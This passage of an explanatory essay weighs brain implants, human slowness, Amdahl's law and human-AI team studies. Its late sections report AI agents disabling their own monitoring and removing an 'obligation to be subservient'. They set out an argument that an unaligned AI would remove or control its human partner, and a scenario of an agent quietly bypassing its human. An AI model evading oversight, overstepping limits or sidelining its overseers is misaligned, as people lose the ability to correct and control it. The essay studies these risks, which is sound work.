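Devices that need no surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested one and found that it never reached half a bit per second, while an ordinary mouse carried about five or six. A P300 speller, another common design, flashes rows and columns of letters and detects the brain's response to the letter the user wants. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (2026) calculates that a choice from 36 characters carries 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 seconds, and more realistically three. That is 1.7 to 3.4 bits per second, even with no errors. Language models can help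 by correcting errors and guessing words, but they can't make the brain respond sooner.

The rates below are only roughly comparable, because researchers measure pointing and language in different ways.

| Activity | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pointing with the Brainfingers interface | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Typing at the average speed of 51 words a minute | 4 |
| Speaking through the UC Davis implant | 5 |
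| Pointing with a mouse | 5 to 6 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Giving a presentation at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |

For someone who can't speak or move, going from nothing to five bits a second is life-changing. A healthy person who had the same operation would communicate through the implant about as fast as she types and more slowly than she talks.

### Forecasts of enhancement

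In 2017 Musk told Urban that people with no disability would be able to use the technology in about eight to ten years, which meant by 2027 at the latest. He added that this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said at the time that this was "not going to happen". The sceptics look right about the date, since Neuralink is still testing whether its implant helps paralysed people. By 2024 Musk said he would consider augmentation for healthy people only after thousands of patients had used implants for years with minimal risk. In the meantime, he hoped to give those patients "superpowers" by letting them communicate faster than anyone else.

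Kurzweil expects humans and computers to merge in 2045, which leaves more time. Altman wrote in a 2017 essay that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. In September 2026 Fortune reported that Kurzweil had joined Subsense, a company working on a brain interface that needs no surgery. The Debrief described Altman's company, Merge Labs, as a direct rival to Neuralink.

The most detailed recent forecast comes from *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026), by a researcher at Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text with a headband. People write while a device records their brain activity, and a model learns to predict the meaning of the text from the recording. Bashkansky reports that the predictions improve linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 improves them as much as going from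 100 to 1,000. She compares the current stage to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that wrote fluent but unreliable text.

In her forecast for 2027, she puts on the band in the morning and reviews what her AI agent did overnight. A graph confuses her and a paragraph annoys her, and every ten seconds the model turns these vague reactions into instructions. By 2030, AI companies train their systems to read the encoded thoughts directly, and by 2035 the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb". She calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible.

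They are a long way from the results Bashkansky reports, which measure how similar the predicted meaning is to the real one, not how often the text is right. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) argues that the gist of a sentence is a more realistic target than its exact words for EEG, a non-surgical method that measures electrical activity through the scalp. Its method looks for three, five or seven keywords from a list of 100. Three such keywords carry about 20 bits, much less than a full sentence. Bashkansky doesn't specify Conduit's hardware, which may record more than EEG does.

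But her scheme may need only the gist. A language model that is given the contents of the screen could turn "confused, graph, labels" into a sensible request, just as a satnav uses a map to correct a rough position. This is the most promising way around the limit of ten bits a second, because the AI would do most of the work of putting her thoughts into words.

It also changes who makes the decisions. Bashkansky has set the system to send instructions without waiting for the confirmation that Jiang considers essential. While she makes coffee, she briefly recalls a lunch appointment, and the agent decides to update a chart for it. That does no harm, but if the surveyor imagines telling a client what she really thinks of him, she won't want her assistant to draft the e-mail, let alone send it. She could tell it to ask first, but then the link would be as slow as her answers. The other way to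 go faster is to let the AI act on its guesses about what she wants, which an AI could do without a connection to her brain.

### Cyborg horses

In an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, answer "No" to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that screens already bring information from the Internet into the brain. The visual system is good at absorbing words, so an implant would be faster than reading only if it also connected new information with what the person already knows and believes. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, scientists are still far from working out the "data format" in which the brain stores knowledge and beliefs. Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are similarly hard to improve on for output.

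Yudkowsky and Soares's last objection is that AI would surpass human minds before anyone could upgrade them to keep up, because making a fast machine is easier than rebuilding an animal to match it. They compare the task to building a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car. This is possible in principle, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when Ford launched the Model T, even by starting work 20 years earlier. They also think an AI could use whatever helped the human, thousands of times faster.

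The comparison is a little unfair to Musk, who doesn't claim that people would match the AI's speed. When Urban asked whether a vast difference in thinking speed would remain, Musk agreed that it would and said that more bandwidth was at least "directionally correct". He wants people to remain connected to the AI, as a rider is to a horse. niplav's reply that this amounts to faster interaction, and so gives only a limited gain, also applies to this weaker claim.

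However, the pace of progress counts against Musk by his own standard. He told Urban he didn't want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface. Since then, AI has gone from beating people at Go to doing a programmer's work for a day or more without help, while the best speech implant has let one man communicate at the speed of an average typist.

The best reply from those who think a direct link would keep humans level with AI is that AI may speed up neurotechnology too. Better decoders have already helped to make implants useful, and AI does a growing share of scientific research. A very capable AI might be able to work out the brain's data format from enough recordings. If progress in implants came to depend more on AI than on neuroscientists, past progress would be a poor guide to how long the remaining work will take.

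Some of the delay has little to do with intelligence, though. Surgeons still have to operate, and regulators will want to see what an implant does to people over several years. Jiang lists recordings that deteriorate over time among the current practical problems, and it takes ten years to test whether a recording lasts that long. Devices like Conduit's avoid surgery, which is one reason to expect them to reach healthy people sooner, but they get a weaker signal. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge might help AI researchers before it helps anyone building implants.

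The link would also probably come too late to do what Musk wanted, which was to prevent AI from becoming a separate party. An AI that can work out how to write knowledge into a human brain is probably ahead of people already. If it is aligned, it might help them catch up, but they wouldn't have needed the implant to align it. If it isn't, they would be letting it design a device with access to their brains.

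This could change if people deliberately slowed AI development, a possibility Bashkansky mentions in passing. Ten extra years would allow longer trials and might show whether thoughts really run at ten bits a second when they don't have to pass through a body. Without such a slowdown, the surveyor will have to use her eyes, voice and thumbs to work with very capable AI.

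## How much a human partner slows a capable AI

An AI agent that shares a job with a person will spend some of the time waiting, because people read, think and type more slowly than it does. How much this matters depends on how much of the job the person keeps and whether their part improves the result. Early writers on the subject looked instead at how much processing power each side would contribute.

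### The biological part of a hybrid

In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended genetic engineering and a direct connection between brains and computers as ways for people to keep up with machines. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, thought genetic engineering was hopeless, because machines would have overtaken people by the time the first engineered children grew up. He welcomed the brain link, which he had long recommended, but expected it to keep people level with AI only until about the middle of the century. He estimated that electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons. He credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with the point that a hybrid brain would eventually be more than 99.999 per cent non-biological, which would make the biological part "pretty trivial".

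The middle of the century is also roughly when Kurzweil expects people and computers to merge. By his own account, then, the human part of the merged mind could become trivial soon after the merger. This didn't trouble him, because he regards machine intelligence as descended from human intelligence and so as the next step of the same civilisation. But the external-brain argument depends on the machine's abilities being the person's own, and descent doesn't make them so, just as it doesn't give the surveyor her grandchildren's abilities.

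In 2008 the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, predicted a war that would kill billions of people, fought over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence. He expected some people to try to avoid choosing a side by adding machine parts to their own brains, but he thought opponents of the machines would see little difference between these cyborgs and the machines. He put the brain's processing rate at about 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second and that of a future handheld device at 10<sup>40</sup>. If someone added such a device to her brain, the brain would supply one part in a trillion trillion of the total processing.

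De Garis expected his device, which would store one bit on every atom, to be possible by about 2020, but nobody has built anything like it. The argument would fail even if his forecast had been right, because a share of processing power is a poor measure of importance. A ship's captain, for example, supplies almost none of the power that moves the ship. In a 2015 survey quoted by a commenter on niplav's post, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reply that the outcome depends on how engineers extend the brain. Someone might stay roughly human and keep her old values if the extension has the same basic plan as the brain and is joined to it gradually, but she might not if the extension consists of programs that work very differently from a brain.

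niplav has a more useful version of the argument, which asks which part of the pair holds the other back. While the AI is worse than the person at most of the task, the AI is the bottleneck, and improving it improves the pair. Once the AI is better at most of what the task requires, the person becomes the bottleneck. She thinks more slowly, and the AI may come to use concepts that it has to translate before she can follow them. The pair may still do better than she would alone, but it could lose to an AI with no partner. A brain link that made her twice as fast would help only until the AI also became twice as fast.

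### Amdahl's law and a ten-hour job

Computer engineers have had a formula for this kind of bottleneck since 1967, when the computer designer Gene Amdahl described what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose that a fraction P of the work speeds up N times and the rest stays as it was. The job then takes this fraction of its original time, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) writes it:

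(1 − P) + P/N

If a survey report takes ten hours, and the surveyor keeps one hour for herself and gives the other nine to an AI, P is 0.9.

| Speed of the AI | AI's part | Surveyor's part | Whole job | Surveyor's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 1.9 hours | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1.09 hours | 92% |
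| 1,000 times faster | 32 seconds | 1 hour | 1.009 hours | 99% |

The report takes at least an hour, however fast the AI becomes. Raising the AI's speed from 10 to 100 times a person's saves 49 minutes, but going from 100 to 1,000 times saves less than five. The crossover that niplav describes comes when the AI is nine times as fast as a person, since the AI's part and the surveyor's part then take an hour each. Doubling the surveyor's speed, with an implant or anything else, only lowers the minimum to half an hour, and even that may be hard to achieve if people decide things at about ten bits a second.

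The formula also gives the delay from keeping her. If an AI that is ten times faster could also do her hour of work, the whole report would take one hour instead of 1.9, a little over half the time. If the AI were 100 times faster, the report would take six minutes without her and 65 with her, nearly 11 times as long. Her part still takes an hour, but the relative delay grows as the AI gets faster.

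The hour matters a great deal to a bank whose computers are under attack, and to a firm whose competitor delivers in six minutes, if clients come to expect that speed. A client who has already waited three weeks for a survey won't notice it.

### When the human share isn't fixed

The calculation assumes that the steps happen in sequence, with the AI idle while the surveyor works. An agent can avoid most of this idle time by starting the next report while she reads the last one, much as Licklider's time-sharing let a computer serve other users while one user thought. Then only the client has to wait. But she still spends an hour on each report, so the firm can finish eight in an eight-hour day, no matter how many agents it runs. Without her, a single agent working 100 times faster than a person could finish 80.

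Amdahl's law also assumes that the human share stays the same, and this assumption matters most. A rival formula, Gustafson's law, drops it. People who get a faster computer tend to give it bigger jobs, so the computer's part grows while the rest may not. Suppose the surveyor still spends an hour giving directions, and an AI 100 times faster than a person works for nine hours. In those 10 hours they do what would once have taken 901, so she hardly slows the work.

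The difficulty is that a job 90 times larger probably contains more decisions that need her. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model around this problem. A task consists of E decisions, and the AI can't guess what the person wants for a fraction ν of them. She has to specify those. She also has to check the output, correct mistakes and divide the work into pieces the AI can manage, and in the model each of these takes a roughly constant amount of effort per decision. Her total effort is therefore

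H = (ν + c<sub>v</sub> + c<sub>c</sub> + c<sub>d</sub>) × E

where the three c's stand for checking, correcting and dividing up. A better AI makes the bracket smaller, but a job twice as large still takes twice as much of her effort. Liang ran simulations in which specifying one decision costs one unit of effort. When 30 per cent of the decisions were new to the agent, the person spent 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much better one that could correct many of its own errors.

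Liang admits that the result is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows directly from the assumptions. Those assumptions can fail in several ways. One instruction may settle many decisions at once. If the surveyor tells the agent to follow the hedge unless an older map disagrees, it may not have to ask her about 50 separate stretches of boundary. Software can check some work automatically, such as code that comes with tests or a mathematical proof in a formal language. An agent that learned her preferences as it worked would ask her less and less often, so her effort would grow much more slowly than the job. Liang thinks this last possibility is the most likely way for the model to be wrong.

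Liang's other reason for expecting people to stay busy is reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. If the surveyor wants at least an 80 per cent chance that the agent has made no error since her last check, she has to check every 22 steps. Liang argues that this burden falls slowly, since each extra "nine" of reliability takes developers about as much work as the one before. But by the same formula, an agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time needs a check only every 223 steps. Each extra nine cuts the number of checks about tenfold, so the burden falls quickly if developers keep adding them.

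*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person's working time as proportional to the gap between the AI's accuracy and the accuracy the task requires. The human share is therefore not fixed and falls to zero once the AI is accurate enough. The model gets this result by treating human and AI work as perfect substitutes, which simplifies the analysis but leaves out anything only a person can supply, such as knowing what she wants.

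Two arrangements would cut the surveyor's hour sharply. She could set the goal once and leave the rest to the agent, which would take her at least the few minutes needed to explain the goal. Alternatively, she could check only a sample. If checking everything takes her an hour, checking a tenth takes six minutes, and with an AI 100 times faster than a person, the whole report takes about 11 minutes.

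Sampling is good for judging whether work is generally sound but bad for finding rare mistakes. If two of the report's 200 boundary points are wrong and she checks 20 at random, she has an 81 per cent chance of missing both. That may be fine for a garden fence, but for a property line going to court she will want to check all 200, or at least have a second system pick out the doubtful ones.

### A slow partner who improves the work

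Amdahl's law covers only time. If the surveyor catches the two wrong points in that hour, the client may be glad to pay for it, so a fair comparison has to include quality.

There are two ways to make that comparison, and they often give opposite answers. Researchers call it augmentation when a person with an AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Augmentation matters to the surveyor if she has decided to do the job and wants to do it well. Her employer needs to know about synergy, because the employer is choosing between the pair and the AI alone.

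A person can improve an AI's work by giving a second opinion, but only if that opinion is at least partly independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a scientist and an AI may make the same mistakes because both rely on the same papers, data and conventional assumptions. If the agent has put a boundary in the wrong place because the official map is wrong, the surveyor has to walk to the hedge or remember something the agent has never read, since checking the report against the same map won't reveal the error.

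### Chess teams

For a long time the best-known evidence for synergy came from chess. Vinge suggested in 1993 that human-computer teams should be allowed into tournaments. In 1998, a year after losing to the IBM computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov organised such a match in León, Spain. He and the grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a computer beside the board, and they drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month before, but most of his advantage disappeared when both players had a machine to do the calculating.

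In 2005 an online chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. Kasparov later credited their skill at getting the programs to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players using computers with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player using a computer with a worse process.

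This result was true of the chess programs of 2005, but people quoted it for years as a general lesson about AI. The programs kept improving, and eventually a person who overruled one was far more likely to make the move worse than better. In correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and the rules allow computers, most games at the top level now end in draws. A skilled player may still add something, but seldom enough to win.

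Chess makes it unusually hard for a human partner to stay useful, because the rules never change, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. The surveyor's work is less clearly defined, since a client may not know what he wants until he sees the first draft. Still, the chess teams followed the course that niplav describes. People helped while the programs had weaknesses that people could see, and teams were the best players in the world for perhaps a decade or two.

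### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

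The average conceals a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
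| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule, so they overrule some of the right ones.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 standard deviations when they chose between fixed options, as in judging whether a review is fake, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain came from only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was too large to be explained by chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI the parts of the job that each did better.

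These experiments mostly tested simpler software than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* and found much the same results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the teams did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The earlier loss was 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence that teams have got worse. The papers all had to pass peer review, which takes time, so many of the models in them must be old by now.

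In the newer review, teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task came closer to synergy, or achieved it more often, than teams in which both did the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether dividing the work caused the better results, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

The review is also an example of people checking samples of an AI's work. AI agents did the searching, sorted through 15,495 papers, read the promising ones and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different developer checked more. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were small and that errors could have slipped through. But the agents can now update the review whenever new studies appear, which would be impractical if people had to read everything.

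### Doctors, consultants and programmers

Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did worse on diagnostic cases than GPT-4 alone. The doctors with access had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it had 74, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92.

People can lose the benefit of a good AI by trusting it too little or too much. In one study that Margondai and colleagues cite, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, so the predictions brought no improvement on average. In another, radiologists reading breast scans normally got about 80 per cent right, but only 20 to 45 per cent when what they believed was an AI suggested a wrong answer. More experienced radiologists were also misled, but less so. Recruiters given a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters given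 a deliberately imperfect one.

The last result suggests that improving the AI can sometimes make a team worse. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this should happen. In their model, a worker with limited time decides how much care to give each project, and so how many to take on. If she judges the AI correctly, a better AI always helps, because she can safely spend less time on each project and finish more of them. If she overrates the AI, she may cut back so far that the lost care outweighs the AI's improvement. If she underrates it, the team still improves, but slowly, because she keeps checking things that don't need it. The model is theoretical, but it fits the findings on radiologists and recruiters well.

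*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) has the most direct evidence on what happens as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, with one of 13 language models or with none. Experienced graders gave the work done with AI an average of 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for the work done without it. People with AI also worked faster, and each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by a further 8 per cent, or about two minutes out of 25.

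Models trained with more computing power produced better work when Merali tested them alone, but when people used them, the quality of the finished work stayed about the same whichever model they had. Merali infers that people stop once the work seems good enough, which limits what the model can contribute. The pay may have encouraged this, since a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a 7, but the average grade was well below 5, so most people had a reason to do better. With only 13 models, one or two unusual ones could also have hidden a modest improvement. Participants used a plain chatbot, and today's agents might have helped them more.

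An improvement of 8 per cent a year is small compared with the improvement in the models over the same period, as one would expect from Amdahl's law if most of the time went on the person's own reading and deciding. Sometimes work even takes longer with AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason for caution about people's own reports of how much AI helps them.

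However, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found synergy between people and GPT-4o, which did better together than GPT-4o did alone. People also did much better with a small, weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, than without it. The large performance gap between the two models working alone was much smaller when each had a human partner. The paper attributes the benefit to people's skill in working with AI, which includes drawing out useful answers, looking for errors and relying on the AI to the right degree, rather than to simply copying its answers.

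The narrower gap means that a skilled person can make up for a weak model, but also that a team gains less than one would hope from replacing a weak model with a strong one. The experiment shows that people could improve on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, and the earlier reviews give a reason to expect the benefit of a human partner to shrink as models outperform people by more.

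The studies of teams have their own bias, however, because comparing a team with the AI alone requires a task that the AI can do alone and a way of marking the answer. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, this leaves out jobs that neither side could do without the other. It also leaves out much of the work of deciding what the job is. According to Fortune (2025), junior lawyers who used to research and draft memos now check the facts in an AI's memo and edit it. The most senior lawyers often benefit most, because they can quickly tell whether an argument is sound and will work in front of a particular judge. That ability depends on skills they built up by writing memos themselves, and no experiment with an answer key would measure it very well.

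### The human share of AI research

AI research is a good place to look for what people still contribute to work done with AI, because the companies doing it have the best models, know how to use them and badly want to go faster. If people only slowed the work down, these companies would probably have noticed.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. As in the ten-hour example, speeding up one part of the work helps little once the other parts take most of the time. Writing code may not have been what held the research up. Experiments also have to wait for computing power, so people needn't be the only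 bottleneck, or even the main one.

The 88 per cent figure counts all changes in which a person played some part, however small. A programmer who types "use the other database" has steered a change that may have taken an agent an hour. The human share of the effort could therefore be far below 88 per cent, although each of those changes still had to wait for a person.

Inventing new methods seems harder for AI than carrying them out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and gave them a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results, which is a reason to keep a person checking. Two newer models did better without fully solving the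 task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested what researchers often call taste, the ability to choose which experiment to run next. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude drew the conclusions. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 human experts. The tested models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

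TasteVal and Epoch AI's result are compatible, because choosing well among experiments on a given problem is different from finding a new method. But optimists expected people to keep judgments like the choice of experiments while machines did the routine work. Licklider's division of labour, in which people framed the hypotheses and computers did the preparation, no longer describes what each side does better.

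People used to outperform AI at any research task that took more than a few hours. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. The advantage on longer work has since shifted towards AI, including on day-long programming jobs.

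The human share of the work is therefore shrinking, and it is shrinking fastest where someone can state the goal clearly and check the result easily. People still contribute most where the problem is new or the goal is unsettled, though nobody has shown that this will stay true. Even when people do less of the work, waiting for them can take up most of the time. If the surveyor's hour shrinks to ten minutes and an AI does everything else 1,000 times faster than she could, the AI needs 35 seconds, and waiting for her takes about 94 per cent of the total time.

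## Whether a capable AI would keep its human partners

If waiting for the surveyor takes up 94 per cent of a job, the easiest way to speed up the job is to stop asking her. The conclusion of the slow-component argument is that the AI or its owner will do this. But a difference in speed alone doesn't prove that they will, because keeping a slow partner may require few resources, or the partner may supply something the AI can't.

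### Planning around a person

An AI could bypass people because they are slow, even if it doesn't dislike them. Suppose the surveyor's agent has a report due at five and needs to know which of two hedges marks a boundary. It can message her and expect an answer in 40 minutes, or compare three old maps in ten seconds and be nearly as likely to get it right. An agent that tries to save time will use the maps. If it makes the same choice a few hundred times a year, she will stop being involved in the work, even though nobody decided to exclude her.

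Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* makes a similar comparison in describing a website where AI agents hire people. For the AI, hiring a person is much like calling an external service, as when one program gets a weather forecast from another. Switching to a faster forecast service would not imply contempt for the slower one.

A planner may even use AI for steps that people do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a model of a firm that divides a sequence of steps between people and AI. Consecutive AI steps form a "chain", and a person checks only the chain's final output. Giving a middle step to a person breaks the chain and adds a checkpoint.

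Suppose the surveyor needs ten minutes to check any stretch of the agent's work, regardless of its length. If the agent does all nine steps, she spends ten minutes checking the report. If she does the fifth step herself, in five minutes, she has to check the first four steps before she builds on them and the last four afterwards, so she spends 25 minutes in total. Her fifth step would have to be much better than the agent's to justify the extra 15 minutes.

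Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on the work that people already give to AI. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given kind of step where it also did the neighbouring ones. A language model worked out the task order in one of their two datasets, which could have distorted the result, but the runs also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. Firms and workers now make most of the decisions about which steps AI does, but an agent planning its own work would face the same costs.

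### An AI with aims of its own

niplav gives a different reason for an AI to leave people out, which has nothing to do with how slow they are. It concerns instrumental goals, the things an agent wants because they help it get something else. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, and it is a convergent one, because it helps with almost any plan. niplav argues that an unaligned AI merged with a human being would have a convergent instrumental reason to remove her:

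1. The AI tries to achieve its goal as fully as possible.
2. The person has different aims and can interfere with the AI's actions or change its goals.
3. While she can do that, the AI can't achieve its goal as fully as it could without her.
4. So the AI has a reason to remove her, whatever its goal is.

For example, an AI whose only goal is to complete as many surveys as possible would complete more if nobody could stop it from sending drones over private gardens. A faster person would be more of an obstacle because she would notice the drones sooner. If niplav is right, an implant that let the surveyor keep up with an unaligned AI would give the AI more reason to get rid of her. Altman hoped that merging would prevent a conflict between people and AI, but this argument suggests that the conflict would arise between the merged partners.

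The AI wouldn't have to remove its human partner to stop her from interfering. niplav points out that an AI able to write directly to her nervous system might take control of her and use her to start more copies of itself on better computers. She would still be part of the system, but hardly a partner. A link that only reads from the brain would avoid this particular danger.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, that AI systems will be maximisers, meaning that they pursue a goal as far as it will go. niplav assumes this for the practical reason that nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. An AI that stopped at a good enough result, or one that wanted people to be able to correct it, would have less to gain from removing anyone. niplav accepts both exceptions and concludes that merging helps to make AI safe only if the AI is already aligned or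 isn't a maximiser.

Even a maximiser might keep people for a long time. It would need them as long as they ran the power stations and repaired its hardware, and if it tried to remove them and failed, they might shut it down. Years of partnership would therefore be only weak evidence that partnership was itself one of the AI's goals.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents had worked around restrictions. These reports are not evidence that the agents judged people too slow. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation" for it yet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases with minimal real-world impact. Anthropic judged the models' actions in some more serious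 incidents misaligned, but found that the models had never left their assigned exercises to do something else and had sometimes tried to stop. This looks more like pursuing an assigned task too hard than pursuing a separate aim.

At least one incident did concern deference to people. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". But even an agent with no wish for independence may weaken a human check because it interferes with the agent's task.

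### When people make the decision

Other people could also choose to drop an AI's human partners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity might lose its influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any AI seizing power or conspiring to do so.

Two surveying firms might use the same AI, with one having its surveyor spend an hour on every report and the other having the AI do the whole report and delivering it in six minutes. Each firm's AI would be doing exactly what its owner wants. The director of the slower firm may like his surveyor and believe that her work improves the reports, but if clients care more about price and speed, he will eventually have to give up the hour she spends on each report or lose his business. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to face the same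 choice.

No AI in this scenario is misaligned. Better alignment could speed up the process, because an owner will hand over more decisions to an AI that reliably does what he asks. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

They describe other pressures in the same direction. A surveyor takes years to train, whereas a firm can run another copy of an AI for the price of the computing power. The firm must pay its employees a minimum wage, contribute to their social security and keep them safe, but few comparable rules apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it. If the firm stops taking trainees because it thinks agents will soon do the work, it will have to rely on agents when its surveyor retires, even if the agents turn out worse than it hoped.

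Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI could make governments less responsive to their citizens. Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because it needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped to make states more responsive. A government that wants an educated workforce, for example, has a reason to build schools whether or not anyone votes for them. If it could raise most of its revenue by taxing the profits of AI companies, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if every AI involved obeyed it perfectly.

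Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that killed off its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could keep spreading it without them, that limit would disappear.

These changes would reinforce each other. Voters might ask their government to protect human jobs, but companies that grew rich by replacing people could use some of that wealth to lobby against such protection. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs.

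Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see what is happening will organise against it, and their opposition could slow or reverse the process. In an image he borrows from the historian Alex Roland's book on military technology, an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

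Jedlička is right that nothing makes the slide inevitable. But even if people can refuse together, one person acting alone, like the director of the slower firm, may find it very hard to refuse. Resistance would have to change the rules for all the firms at once. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to try this, but much less reason to expect them to succeed.

### Gradual or sudden

AI already matches or beats people at many tasks, but firms haven't yet replaced most of their staff. Imas, Koh and Legg, economists and AI researchers who work with Google DeepMind, offer an explanation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). In their model, people and AI agents form competing firms. They distinguish between competence, which is skill at particular tasks, and coordination, which is the ability to work well with others.

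In their example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers have the opposite scores. Every product needs both. The model therefore measures competence with the harmonic mean, a kind of average that a weak skill pulls down sharply. For a coder working alone, it is

2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8

and a writer working alone gets the same result. A team with equal numbers of each has an average score of 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as anyone in the team, but less competent than the team. Comparing AI with one person at a time can therefore make people look more replaceable than they are.

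The other half of the explanation is that firms can't grow for ever, because people lose information and pull in different directions when there are too many of them. The best size for a firm in the example is

1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c is how well its members coordinate, on average. The coders and writers score 0.75, which gives a best size of six. At 0.9, it would be between 16 and 17. At 1, there is no limit, and a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

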